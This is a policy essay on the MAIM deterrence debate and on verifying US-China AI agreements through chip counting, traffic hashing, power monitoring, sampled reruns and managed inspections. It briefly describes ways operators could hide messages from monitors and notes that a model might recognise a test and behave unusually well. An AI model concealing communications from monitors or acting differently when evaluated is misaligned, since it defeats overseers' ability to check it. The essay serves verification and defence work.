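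Rehman and colleagues fear that intense mutual surveillance would multiply misunderstandings and produce a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor information could cause premature attacks, but blame this danger on the race to superintelligence. They argue that states would be suspicious even without MAIM, and that agreed thresholds and transparency could make them less so. This is a good defence of the agreements but a weaker one of the threat itself, because a government that has promised to attack when it sees a recursion will find it harder to ignore a doubtful report of one.

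The two sides also disagree about who would be the aggressor. Rehman and colleagues call the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja say that description better fits the pursuit of total dominance, and that sabotaging it would be self-defence. The dispute depends on when a research project becomes a hostile act, which no measurement can settle. But the answer affects whether the threat works, because an American president who saw the threat as blackmail might refuse even a sensible compromise with China. Wildeford and Delaney warn that opponents could portray any deal as weakness.

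### How long the standoff could last

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect that better algorithms and chips will eventually let developers surpass today's frontier without large data centres, leaving rivals much less to attack. They therefore think MAIM could delay superintelligence but is unlikely to prevent it permanently.

*Superintelligence Strategy* does not expect the standoff to last for decades either. The hope is that states will use the time to agree on inspections, benefit from ordinary AI and become less hostile. A slow, internationally supervised recursion could then begin, with an agreement on sharing the benefits. The paper cites the physicist Arthur Compton as a model of caution, because he would accept no more than a three-in-a-million chance that the first atomic test would ignite the atmosphere. It warns that officials in a race might accept a risk of losing control above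 10%.

A delay could also do harm. States under constant threat might train their most capable AI systems to outwit and overpower foreign rivals. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum worry that such training could encourage the systems to seek power, making them more dangerous to everyone. They acknowledge that states would train AI to serve their own interests anyway, and that a delay would give safety researchers more time. They do not settle whether MAIM would reduce the risk from misaligned AI, or whether it would carry a higher risk of nuclear war than an uncontrolled race.

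### Measures to make sabotage less dangerous

Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to explain in advance which projects they would consider threatening and how their responses would escalate. Governments could start by using the new American-Chinese channel for AI incidents, though they may not want to admit that they have prepared attacks.

They also recommend better cyberattacks, so that a state facing a dangerous project would have an option between missiles and doing nothing. They suggest measuring how well MAIM is working by counting the critical unknown software flaws that could disable a major AI project. But a government that revealed such a flaw to prove its power would give its rival the chance to fix it. The rival would therefore have to accept much of the threat without proof.

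The proposal to build large data centres far from cities is easier to justify. It would save lives if an attack happened, but it would require longer power lines and inconvenience staff. It might also make an attack more tempting, since a leader can order one more easily when few people live nearby. That effect is compatible with MAIM, which depends on attacks being possible without mass death. MAIM also includes a proposed agreement not to fortify data centres, modelled on the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited missile defences.

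Chip controls would also support deterrence, because MAIM depends on participants having something to lose and becomes less stable as more groups become able to start a dangerous project or sabotage someone else's.

The most useful measure is to let rivals tell a dangerous project from an ordinary one. Hendrycks and colleagues compare this to the Open Skies Treaty, under which countries allowed unarmed observation flights over their territory. A state could use the threat of sabotage to obtain inspections, and then spare data centres used only to answer customers' questions. States could also install joint off-switches to stop a project together without bombing it. These arrangements address detection and assurance directly. They also depend much less on the threat of sabotage, since two governments that feared an accident could agree to inspections even if neither intended to sabotage the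 other.

### Restraint, resilience and riding it out

Mazarr proposes a strategy called Resilient Equilibrium, which does not rely on threats to stop a rival's AI development. The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI development, and would cooperate against dangers they both fear, such as terrorists using AI to make biological weapons. The United States would also learn as much as possible about foreign AI programmes, invest enough to avoid falling far behind, and prepare its society to withstand attacks and accidents. Its ability to retaliate would have to survive anything a rival's AI could do.

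Mazarr disagrees with Hendrycks and Khoja, who advocate MAIM, about how to protect data centres. He would disperse, conceal and defend them so that nobody could destroy the American AI industry in a first strike. Hendrycks and Khoja would keep projects visible and vulnerable, because a secret, heavily protected race might cause panic. Mazarr's plan also requires each country to know the other's progress thoroughly, which neither could do if both hid their facilities well. One way to resolve this conflict would be to share some information through inspections while protecting the equipment itself.

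Frelinger and Mueller also rely on resilience in their AGI Rideout strategy, which draws on the developments that stabilised the superpowers' nuclear rivalry. Rideout aims neither to win the race nor to slow it. It requires less of China than Mazarr's strategy, which includes promises from both sides, and the United States could start it alone.

Neither strategy requires the United States to recognise when a foreign project becomes dangerous, which is a major advantage over MAIM. Both are weakest if a recursion runs out of control within months, the case *Superintelligence Strategy* treats as most dangerous, because stronger power grids and spare data centres might then be of little use. The choice depends partly on how likely that case is and partly on how much risk of war a government will accept to prevent it. If development is gradual, as Mazarr expects, resilience is clearly the better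 foundation. If it is sudden, a government has more reason to want a way of stopping the project, though it will also have less time to decide whether to use it.

### A race that fear of disaster may not stop

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) argues that once a race is under way, states may not hold back without a threat of sabotage, even if an AI disaster would hurt everyone. The paper models a race in which being first brings a large prize and being second brings almost nothing. When a player deploys its AI depends on how the payoff from going first compares with the payoff from going second. The harm from a disaster is the same in both payoffs, so it cancels out of the comparison, however large it is.

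In a simplified example, the winner gets a prize of 100 and spends 20 to deploy, for a net gain of 80. The loser gets nothing, and the example ignores what the loser spent. If both sides race, each has an even chance of winning. Any deployment brings the same chance of disaster, which would hurt both sides equally. The expected cost in the table is that chance multiplied by one side's loss from the disaster.

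| What happens | Your payoff if the expected cost is 50 | If it is 100 | If it is 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both sides hold back | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| You deploy and your rival holds back | 30 | −20 | −920 |
| Both sides race | −10 | −60 | −960 |
| You hold back and your rival deploys | −50 | −100 | −1,000 |

If your rival races, you gain 40 by racing too, whichever column applies. Tan calls the conditions under which states deploy despite a negative expected return the "suicide region", which grows with the size of the disaster. At an expected loss of 1,000, deployment would be worthwhile in itself only for a prize above 1,020, yet both sides race for a prize of 100.

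The result changes if your rival might hold back, because you would then gain by deploying in the first column but lose in the other two. In a RAND model, Lisa Abraham and colleagues examine the choice before a race begins. According to Tan, they find that mutual restraint can be stable when the misalignment risk outweighs the advantage of going first. In the table, 100 and 1,000 exceed the advantage of 80, while 50 does not. The two models are therefore compatible. The prospect of a large disaster can persuade both sides not to start a race, but Tan assumes they have already started.

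His result also depends on the disaster being equally likely and equally harmful to you whether or not you join the race. Suppose the expected loss of 1,000 comes from a 10% chance of losing 10,000. If your joining made both sides hurry and raised that chance to 11%, your expected loss would grow by 100, more than the 40 you could gain. You would then do better to stay out even if your rival raced. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that racing does increase the danger, and that a country that holds back makes its rival less likely to race. Tan's result is therefore a warning about a race that neither side thinks it can influence, and governments should not assume they are in one.

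Tan predicts that smaller AI disasters would not be effective warnings, because the prize for winning would remain. That follows if competitors still expect each other to race. A frightening accident could change those expectations, particularly if governments had a way to show each other that they had stopped racing.

In Tan's model, the threat of sabotage could help by penalising states that race. If the penalty fell only on those states and exceeded 40 on the table's scale, holding back would be the better choice in every case. Losing a data centre could be such a penalty, since the loss would not cancel out the way a shared disaster does. The threat would work only if the rival could be relied on to sabotage states that raced and spare those that held back. Tan instead proposes legal liability for unsafe deployment. To close the suicide region entirely, he sets it at twice the loss each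 side would suffer in a disaster, a sum that no existing court could collect from a great power.

Tan also proposes sharing the prize. If the winner handed over 40 of its 100, each side would have 40 before subtracting the harm from a disaster, and neither would gain by being first. The winner might break this promise once it had the AI, so the sharing would have to begin earlier, perhaps with joint ownership of the project. Tan expects verification to slow the race during development but become unstable near the end, when a state close to success could gain by abandoning the agreement and finishing alone. Sharing the prize would reduce that incentive.

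## How agreed verification works

Threats against developers that cheat and promises to share the prize both depend on someone finding out what developers are doing. Under agreed verification, the developer or its government helps outsiders find this out. Harack and colleagues call the side trying to show its compliance the prover and the side checking it the verifier. In a treaty between rival states, each would play both roles. If the prover cooperates, the verifier can enter a data centre, count the chips and attach instruments to them, but it can only check claims specific enough to be proved false.

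### Turning a promise into a claim

No inspector can test a government's promise not to race towards dangerous AI. A ban on training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP is easier to check, but a company could still evade it by stopping a run just below the limit, copying the weights to another building and calling the rest a new run. It could also leave post-training out of the total. A checkable version would have to close these gaps, as in the first row of the table.

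| Promise | Checkable claim | What would contradict it |
|---|---|---|
| No very large training runs | This year, no model at the listed sites received more than 10²⁶ FLOP of training, including post-training, attempts generated for reinforcement learning, and the training of any earlier model it started from | Enough unexplained chip time for a larger run |
| These chips only serve users | The chips run only the listed models and never change their weights | A recorded job that turns out to be training |
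| This model passed this test | The weights with a stated digital fingerprint gave the recorded answers, and the public service uses the same weights | An answer from the service that those weights could not have produced |

*AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, a post by the hardware engineering firm Amodo, gives similar examples of claims to verify and adds another, that a developer is training with agreed code and data. Amodo asks companies and governments which claims matter most to them, because some verification tools suit several claims and others only one. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a paper that the Safe AI Forum published on November 24, also examines how to turn governance goals into checkable claims.

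*There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, a working draft on LessWrong, argues that even precise totals, such as a model's training compute, reveal too little about what a developer is making. It calls for evidence about individual computing jobs, down to what went into a model and what came out. A limit on compute is easier to define, though, and states might reasonably start there.

The claim that no large training run took place also has to be checked indirectly. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, MIRI's technical report of November 2024, describes a method called compute accounting, in which the operator shows what its chips were doing and the verifier works out whether the unexplained time was long enough for a violation.

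A data centre with 100,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, has 876 million chip-hours in a year. A cautious verifier assumes that chips ran at full speed during any unexplained time. At that speed, reaching a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP would take about 28 million chip-hours, or 3.2% of the year's total, so the operator has to account for roughly 97% of its chip time. If the limit were 10²⁴ FLOP, as in the draft treaty by MIRI researchers, a violation would take 0.03% of the total, and the operator would have to account for 99.97%.

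### Declaring and counting the chips

The operator of this data centre first declares the type, serial number and position of each chip, and the cables that connect the chips. The declaration gives inspectors something to compare with what they find in the building, but it is not proof by itself. The UN Scientific Advisory Board likewise says that developers' reports on their models do not replace outside checks.

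Inspectors then visit, count the racks and open some of the servers to confirm that they contain the declared chips. MIRI's *Summary*, a plain-language version of the technical report, compares these visits to inspections under the START nuclear treaties and says they could begin almost immediately. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) also rates physical inspection as ready to use now, but notes that it takes a lot of labour and cannot provide continuous monitoring.

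Counting the machines at a site shows how much computing the site could do, but not what it is computing. According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, an inspector in the same room as a computer can learn essentially nothing about its work without special tools.

After the inspectors leave, the operator could move chips elsewhere or run an extra cable out of the building. Seals and cameras make this harder. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* doubts that seals alone will ever stop a highly capable state, and proposes that cameras, sensors or guards also watch the monitoring equipment itself. If all this works, the verifier knows that the counted chips are still there and that no unrecorded cable leaves the site.

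Inspectors can also check that chips are off. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty in which a coalition led by the United States and China would restrict large training runs and dangerous AI research. If nobody can verify what chips are doing, the draft would require the operator to switch them off and inspectors to keep checking that they are off. This is the most reliable check proposed for a known chip, but also the most wasteful, because the chip can no longer do permitted work.

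### Recording the traffic

To let the chips keep running, the verifier needs evidence of what they do, and one source is the data that enters and leaves the site. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a gateway that would sit on every link between the chips and the outside world. It would compute hashes of the traffic, which are short codes that change if anyone alters even one character. The verifier would receive only the hashes, and the operator would keep the data.

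Weeks later, the verifier could pick a few minutes of traffic and demand the original data. The operator would feed it into a secure machine, which would recompute the hashes. If they matched the earlier ones, the operator had not rewritten its records. A match would not show that the operator had described the data truthfully, so the operator would also list what each stretch of traffic contained, such as a particular customer's question and the answer.

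An operator might try to hide messages in parts of the traffic that nobody examines, such as fields that computers normally fill with arbitrary numbers, or the timing of the gaps between packets. The gateway would overwrite those fields and change the timing. Where the numbers must stay unpredictable for security, the operator and verifier would generate them together so that neither could choose them.

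The records allow some simple comparisons. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a service which sends its answers one token (a word or part of a word) at a time adds about 200 bytes of packaging to each token. If the operator says it served ten billion tokens this way in a day, at least 2 terabytes should have left the building. If only 0.2 terabytes left, the chips were probably doing something else for much of the day. The operator could pad the traffic with meaningless text, but it would have to explain that text when the verifier asked for that part of the data.

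A tap at the edge of the site cannot detect a job whose results stay inside. Cankaya and colleagues acknowledge that their gateway would not directly prevent secret work, only make it hard to get the results out. This protects better against smuggling out large results than small ones. A model with a trillion weights takes up about 2 terabytes at two bytes per weight, which would be difficult to smuggle out through hidden codes. But the lesson of a secret experiment might fit into one sentence, which an employee could memorize and take off the site.

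The gateway is a detailed design that nobody had built when the paper appeared in June 2026. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration version to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months. Amodo says it is building a pilot that combines network taps with reruns on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips.

### Measuring the power

The electric current a chip draws changes with the work it is doing, so a meter inside the building can reveal much more than the total load that outsiders estimate. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) clamped a probe to the supply of one H200 and recorded 23.4 hours of current. He gave his software recordings of only the declared work, which was idling, reading users' prompts and generating answers, and it flagged anything that looked different.

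The detector flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second samples of training, including training disguised in five ways. Kimpson also ran it as a continuous monitor on a day when training alternated with serving users. It detected all 188 episodes of training that he scored, after a median of three seconds, and raised one alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

Other researchers have taught software to recognise training from examples. As Kimpson reports, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, got 97% accuracy from a chip's current. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training with Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, reached 98% with measurements from the chips themselves. Some disguises that were not among the examples were much harder to detect, and in the worst case cut Rahman and Tajdari's detection rate to 43%. Kimpson's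 approach does not depend on knowing the disguises in advance, because the operator has to make hidden training look like permitted work, not just unlike ordinary training.

Its weakness is the recording of permitted work. Kimpson's software used 340 samples of that work to set how unusual a signal had to be to trigger an alarm. When he mixed in 18 samples of training, 90 seconds in total, the software stopped detecting the best-disguised training run and gave no sign of a fault. The verifier therefore has to ensure that no training takes place during the recording. It should also periodically test the monitor with training that resembles what a cheat would run.

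An alarm means only that the chip did something undeclared. The monitor was in alarm 99.8% of the time when the chip did undeclared work that had nothing to do with AI. It also raised alarms during training that discarded every update and so produced no model. An operator might have an innocent reason for either.

The experiment used one chip and a model with 168 million weights, thousands of times smaller than a frontier model. None of the disguises adapted to the monitor. The false-alarm rate is uncertain because the test included less than half an hour of serving users. If each of 100,000 chips raised one false alarm every 8.8 hours, inspectors would get about 11,000 an hour. They would need far fewer false alarms per chip, or a way to measure many chips together, which Kimpson did not test.

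### Rerunning a random sample

The traffic and power records narrow down what happened, but the operator's list of jobs might still be false. The most direct check is to repeat a job. The operator supplies the code, the inputs and, for training, the starting checkpoint. A computer that both sides trust then reruns the job and compares the result with the record.

The verifier does not need to repeat everything. If a share *f* of the recorded work is false and the verifier checks *n* independent pieces, the chance of finding at least one false piece is

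1 − (1 − *f*)*ⁿ*.

If a fraction *f* of the work is false, each check misses it with probability 1 − *f*, and all *n* checks miss it with probability (1 − *f*)*ⁿ*. If 1% of the work is false, 300 checks have about a 95% chance of finding some of it. This chance does not depend on the size of the data centre, so 300 checks are as effective for a billion pieces of work as for a million.

| Share of work that is false | Pieces checked | Chance of finding at least one |
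|---|---|---|
| 3.2% | 93 | 95% |
| 1% | 100 | 63% |
| 1% | 300 | 95% |
| 0.1% | 300 | 26% |
| 0.1% | 3,200 | 96% |
| 0.03% | 9,450 | 95% |

The top and bottom rows correspond to the two training limits in the example, 10²⁶ and 10²⁴ FLOP. The stricter limit needs about a hundred times as many checks, but that is still practical. If each piece is one hour of one chip's work, 100 trusted chips could repeat 9,450 pieces in about four days, while the data centre does 2.4 million chip-hours a day. The verifier can also spread its checks over time. If 1% of the work is false, 25 checks a month have a 22% chance of finding some of it in any one month and a 95% chance over a year.

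The formula assumes that the operator cannot guess which pieces the verifier will choose, so the operator has to hand over its hashes before the verifier draws the sample. The verifier should also sample randomly from the chips' running time rather than from the list of jobs. Otherwise an operator could enter a month of forbidden training as a single job among a million short ones, and the verifier would almost certainly miss it in 300 checks.

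A rerun must also be able to detect false work. Chips can round numbers slightly differently each time, so a rerun of honest work may not match the original exactly, and a dishonest operator could hide small changes within the permitted difference. If reruns detect only half of the false pieces they examine, 300 checks at *f* = 1% have a 78% chance of detecting at least one. Reruns can also wrongly flag honest work. If one piece of honest work in a thousand fails to match, 3,200 checks of an honest operator have a 96% chance of producing at least one mismatch, the same as the chance of catching an operator that falsified 0.1% of its work.

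*There is no need for mutually trusted chips* therefore recommends that engineers measure how often such a system fails by accident before anyone relies on it, and that both sides agree in advance how to investigate a mismatch. The draft's assessment of sampling is otherwise optimistic, because a state must get past every check to keep its cheating secret, while the verifier needs to catch it only once. This reasoning holds if the checks are independent, but the draft also notes that a state could practise on a copy of the equipment, and a trick that reliably fools one check may fool all of them.

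Finding a computer that both sides trust is harder than doing the arithmetic. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* calls it "a tall order". In the LessWrong draft's proposal, each side would supply its own processors and the outputs would be compared, so a rigged processor's output would not match the other side's. The two sides would need to trust only simple optical parts that have no software and that either side could take apart.

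### Chips that nobody declared

The sampling formula does not cover undeclared chips, because the verifier draws its sample from declared work. Even if all 300 checks at the example's data centre find nothing wrong, a hidden site with 10,000 chips, each achieving 40% of its peak speed, could complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in about 290 days. More checks at the declared site would not reveal the hidden run.

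Koopmanschap and Barten treat this as two problems, tracking new chips and finding those that already exist outside the system. They compared eight proposals for international agreements and found that the proposals focused mostly on a third problem, stopping declared sites from breaking the rules.

Supply records are the best way to account for new chips. Three companies make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and ASML alone makes the most advanced lithography machines. Inspectors at a few factories could record each chip as it left and confirm that it arrived at a monitored site. Governments could stop production at any factory that refused inspection. If this worked, the verifier would need to search for hidden chips only once, when the agreement began.

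For chips sold earlier, the verifier can compare sales records with declarations. If a country received a million chips according to the records but declares 950,000, it has to explain the other 50,000. If some broke or were exported, the owner can produce the remains or the export papers. The verifier could not ignore the difference, because 50,000 working chips running at 40% of peak speed could reach 10²⁶ FLOP in 58 days. But old records are incomplete and would leave some chips without a known owner.

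Intelligence agencies can look for those chips from outside, but small sites are hard to recognise. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate that the world has between 10,000 and 30,000 data centres above 0.1 MW, the size of a site with about 100 of Nvidia's H100 chips. No agency could inspect them all, but an agreement could help by letting inspectors visit suspicious buildings at short notice.

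Employees are the other source, because a hidden site needs people to build and run it. The UN Scientific Advisory Board suggests legal protection for those who report on their employers, and MIRI suggests that the parties to an agreement could arrange interviews with insiders in advance. An interview puts less pressure on an employee than secret contact with a foreign agency does, since everyone on a staff list would have to attend. But the state could coach employees before their interviews or leave important ones off the list.

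The chance of finding a hidden site can't be calculated as precisely as the chance of finding a false record, but several weak methods may together give a good chance of detection. For example, if supply records had a 60% chance of revealing a particular site, intelligence had a 50% chance and an employee had a 30% chance, and their failures were independent, there would be an 86% chance that at least one revealed it. These figures are invented, and the real chances would be much lower for a small site with loyal staff than for a large one.

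### Making large training runs impractical

A verifier that cannot easily tell training from serving users could instead limit what the chips can do. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes limits on the connections between chips as especially promising. The operator would divide its chips into groups of, for example, 128. Chips within a group could exchange data quickly. The link out of each group would be fast enough to carry users' questions and the model's answers, but too slow for training across groups.

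Suppose the outside link carries one megabyte per second. If a token takes up four bytes, not counting packaging, a group could send out 100,000 tokens a second using less than half the link's capacity. But to train a trillion-weight model jointly with other groups, it would have to send about 2 terabytes for each full exchange of updates, which would take about 23 days.

This limit requires no access to the operator's code, and MIRI's researchers think engineers could introduce it with minor changes to existing equipment. Inspectors would still have to check that nobody added a faster cable. The verifier would also have to tighten the limit if better methods of distributed training let chips exchange less data or exchange it less often. A single group of chips could also train a smaller model alone. At 40% of peak speed, the 128 chips in the example would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about 226 days,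 so the method suits a high limit on training compute better than a low one.

### Proving which model took a test

To rely on a safety test, a verifier must know that the developer did not swap in a safer model than the one it uses. The verifier can compute a fingerprint of the weights during the test and check that the model in the public service has the same one. This is hard to do without taking the weights. Lawfare explains the general principle of privacy-preserving checks, in which one party runs agreed code on its private data and proves to the other that the result is genuine.

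On November 2, 2026, Anthropic released FlashProve, a research prototype that produces a mathematical proof of which model gave an answer. Ticong's *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* reports that the company tested it on a version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, which has about 400 billion weights. An ordinary processor checked each proof in 17 seconds, but producing one took about 70 to 95 times as much chip time as processing a prompt normally.

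At that price, a developer could realistically prove only a random sample of its answers. FlashProve also requires a version of the model that calculates in whole numbers, while commercial services normally use approximate decimals. Anthropic's researchers checked 192 replies produced by conventional calculation, and every reply contained at least one word that was not the one the whole-number version ranked highest. A developer would therefore have to change how it runs its models or accept a looser check. Anthropic does not maintain the software and has announced no plans to use it in its commercial services.

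Confidential computing, a feature of some recent Nvidia chips, is a cheaper alternative. The chip uses a protected area to run code that both sides have approved, then issues an attestation, a signed report of what it ran. The Oxford Martin initiative considers this usable today, at limited scale, for work that is not very sensitive. MIRI's researchers warn that existing chips may not withstand attacks by a well-resourced state.

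Neither method improves the test itself. The fingerprint would be genuine even if the model recognised the test and behaved unusually well, or if the questions missed its most dangerous skill. In a March 2026 summary, MIRI judged that AI capabilities were still growing faster than evaluators' ability to test them.

### Can a chip report on itself?

Attestation could also replace some visits by inspectors. A chip can prove roughly where it is by answering signals from servers in known places. Since nothing travels faster than light, a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds must be less than 1,500 kilometres from the server. An owner can make the chip seem farther away by delaying the reply, but cannot make it seem closer. The method fails if somebody extracts the secret key the chip uses to sign its replies, because another device could then answer in its place. Key extraction is a bigger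 worry for a treaty between great powers than for a supplier trying to stop ordinary smuggling, as Nvidia is with its new location checks.

MIRI's technical report also describes adding a secure processor to each chip. This processor could save snapshots of the chip's memory, compare them with the declared work and control the chip's connections to other chips. If someone opened the enclosure, the device would destroy the chip. In November 2024 the report estimated that engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips. In June 2026 Cankaya and colleagues still listed tamper-proof enclosures among the proposed solutions.

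*There is no need for mutually trusted chips* argues that it is a mistake for treaties between rivals to rely on chips that both sides must trust. A manufacturer can hide a fault in a chip by changing the material of its transistors without changing the layout, and this is hard to detect even with an electron microscope. Nuclear arms-control researchers spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides could trust, but succeeded only with extremely simple devices. The draft therefore proposes putting monitoring equipment outside the chips. Under the proposal, the equipment should cost less than 10% of the value of the chips it monitors, ideally less than 1%, and operators should be able to install it within weeks or months.

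The draft makes a good case against relying on a single trusted chip in a treaty. But its alternative requires guards, cameras and two sets of equipment at every site. That alternative has not yet undergone hostile testing, though anonymous critics are invited to begin testing it on paper. Domestic regulators face less capable cheats and could accept attestation much sooner.

### What governments could use today

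| Method | State at the end of 2026 | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Counting chips, seals and cameras | Usable now | Countries have to admit inspectors |
| Switching chips off and checking them | Usable now | The chips do no useful work |
| Supply records | Usable now, with gaps | Older chips without a known owner |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Usable now | Employees need protection from their own government |
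| Power monitoring | Prototype, tested on single chips | Large clusters and operators who adapt |
| Network taps and reruns | Pilot in progress on one rack; full gateway only designed | A computer that both sides trust |
| Limits on connections between chips | Proposed, using slightly modified equipment | Better distributed training |
| Confidential computing | Usable now for less sensitive work | Attacks by well-resourced states |
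| Proof of which model answered | Prototype | Chip time and compatibility |
| Location reports from chips | Usable against ordinary smugglers | Theft of the secret key |
| Secure processor added to each chip | Proposed; a 2024 estimate gave under two years for one version | Tampering and hidden faults |

The power, network and proof experiments each cover one part of the process, and none tests the whole process at a working frontier data centre, from the first count to the last rerun. Hostile testing has started, however. Amodo reports that Lucid Computing, a start-up, has fitted monitoring equipment to racks of H100 servers in a research cluster. A government-funded team of attackers decides how to test the equipment and publishes its results, including the failures. Such results would persuade a foreign government more than a demonstration by the equipment's builders would.

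### How soon rules could become verifiable

The Oxford Martin, MIRI and Safe AI Forum papers agree that states will have to combine several methods, but they emphasise different things. Harack and colleagues, writing for the Oxford Martin initiative in July 2025, ask which agreements states could verify. They think states could already verify that partners were using shared AI resources for a common purpose. They expect that states could also verify rules about what data centres compute, though not yet, and only after five years of serious effort. Their plan requires special monitoring equipment in data centres and a separate data centre, checked by all sides, where the private records could be examined. Even then, detailed rules for AI weapons would remain hard to verify, because armed forces would not let the weapons be inspected.

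MIRI's researchers start from three tasks: finding the chips, ruling out large training runs and confirming test results. They say the vast majority of the methods in their report need years of research, but they believe states could verify many agreements very soon if they had to. Both can be true because inspectors with enough access can make up for missing technology.

This explains most of the apparent disagreement with the Oxford Martin paper. Harack and colleagues deliberately assume that treaties may have to cover military and intelligence work without exposing its secrets, while MIRI's researchers assume that governments are frightened enough to accept intrusive checks. Today's methods could therefore support a simple ban on large training runs if the governments involved were willing to open their buildings to inspection and switch off some of their chips, but they could not yet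 support detailed rules for data centres that hold state secrets.

Shih and colleagues, who include both Chinese and Western researchers, distinguish oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification, and regard the three as complementary. Inspections and interviews fit best under oversight, FlashProve under proof, and network taps or limits on connections under infrastructure. In the example's data centre, the verifier would need all three, because inspectors can be refused entry or deceived, a mathematical proof covers only the computation it describes, and equipment is useful only if somebody guards it. Shih and colleagues caution that the mechanisms vary in maturity and need further research and testing, as well as talks with public authorities and industry.

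Political support for that research grew in 2026. Amodo says that on July 28 leading figures from all the major AI developers asked the US government to support tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues want the government to speed up work on verification, even though they are not certain that slowing AI down would do more good than harm. This is sensible because governments can test a network tap without deciding what to ban, and they will have fewer options in a crisis if they wait.

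Shih and colleagues also consider how the United States and China could do this research in a way that both trust. One precedent is the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, in which American and Soviet scientists measured a nuclear explosion at each other's test sites to compare their methods. The United States and China could begin the same way with AI, by testing taps and meters together in an ordinary data centre that holds nothing secret.

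## How inspection can leak secrets or create new weak points

A treaty's inspectors would have to work in buildings that hold many secrets, whereas a joint experiment in an ordinary data centre puts nobody's secrets at risk. Someone with enough access to confirm that a developer is running the model it declared may also be able to copy the weights, learn the training methods, read customers' questions or find out which electrical transformer an attacker should hit. Harack and colleagues call this the transparency-security tradeoff. A state has to reveal information to show that it is complying, and that information can make it less secure.

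The conflict between inspection and secrecy is severe when the information is sensitive and the check exposes much more than the rule requires. It disappears if the other side's spies already know everything the check would reveal. The Biological Weapons Convention has no formal verification protocol, partly because effective inspections might have exposed the trade secrets of ordinary biotechnology companies.

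Inspection can also expose the inspectors' secrets. To test whether a model could help someone build a nuclear weapon, a government needs questions that may reveal what the government knows about such weapons. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, warn that this kind of information could leak to a partner. They still consider verification research one of the more suitable areas for rivals to cooperate on.

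### How spying damaged the inspections of Iraq

After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council created the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) to oversee the destruction of Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles. Iraq hid evidence and often knew where the inspectors would go next. A news report archived by Global Policy Forum says that the United States gave UNSCOM radio scanners and spy-plane photographs to help it counter these efforts, and that a secret eavesdropping operation began in February 1996.

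That operation at least served UNSCOM's purpose of finding hidden weapons, but another did not. Gellman (1999) reported that American intelligence services had placed agents and equipment in the UN teams for three years to eavesdrop on the Iraqi military, without UNSCOM's knowledge. According to Arms Control Today's *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime*, the American technicians who installed and ran the monitoring equipment hid antennas in it that intercepted messages between Iraqi commanders and their units.

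Some of what the press alleged at the time remains doubtful. Two months before Gellman's article, *'Spying' by UNSCOM Denied* (Lippman and Goshko, 1999) reported that US officials called the intelligence they received a by-product of the inspectors' work and denied working with UNSCOM to overthrow Saddam Hussein. A press article on the website of the Federation of American Scientists (1999) claimed that the United States wanted information for future bombing, but noted that newspapers disagreed about which agencies had spied and how. Scott Ritter, a former inspector, suggested that CIA officers on an inspection team might have organised a coup attempt in June 1996, but CBS News reported that he did not offer proof of all his claims.

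Time described how the inspectors gradually turned to espionage because they could not do their job by ordinary means. Inspectors need intelligence when their host is dishonest, and intelligence agencies want the inspectors' access. The same could easily happen with AI, because hidden data centres are hard to find without tips from spies.

Saddam had obstructed inspections partly because he feared that foreign powers would learn how his security services protected him, and the revelations showed that he had some grounds for this fear. The inspectors had already left in December 1998, just before American and British air strikes, but the revelations made it harder for them to return. Arms Control Today wrote that the reports might have fatally undermined UNSCOM's credibility, and the Security Council replaced it a year later. The new body could not start inspections until November 2002. In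 the meantime, American agencies relied on informants such as Curveball, whose story inspectors in Iraq might have disproved much sooner.

The body that replaced UNSCOM tried to keep its distance from intelligence agencies. Its inspectors were UN employees, whereas governments had lent UNSCOM many of its staff. Its head, Hans Blix, accepted intelligence from governments but insisted on giving them none in return. An AI inspectorate could easily adopt both rules, although governments might send it fewer tips if they got nothing back.

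The host can also take precautions. Host representatives accompany nuclear arms inspectors everywhere, according to *Verifying International Agreements on AI*. Escorts should work well in a data centre, where inspectors without special tools can see little besides the machines and cables they came to check. The greater danger is what inspectors bring in or leave behind. Under the Open Skies Treaty, the observed country could examine the foreign aircraft before a flight or insist on supplying its own. A data centre could likewise examine inspectors' tools or provide them, though inspectors would then have to make sure the host had not rigged them.

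### Managed access

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, a member state can demand a "challenge inspection" of a suspicious site in another member state. Rules known as managed access allow the host state to protect secrets unrelated to chemical weapons. It may remove confidential papers, cover equipment, log off computers and restrict chemical analysis to whether relevant chemicals are present. It may also let inspectors pick a random sample of rooms instead of opening them all. If it withholds something, it must make every reasonable effort to show by other means that it is complying.

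This last duty prevents a host from using managed access to obstruct inspectors. Saddam could claim that a building was too sensitive to enter and leave the inspectors to prove otherwise. Under the convention, a host that keeps a room closed has to offer an alternative, such as purchase records or a view from the doorway.

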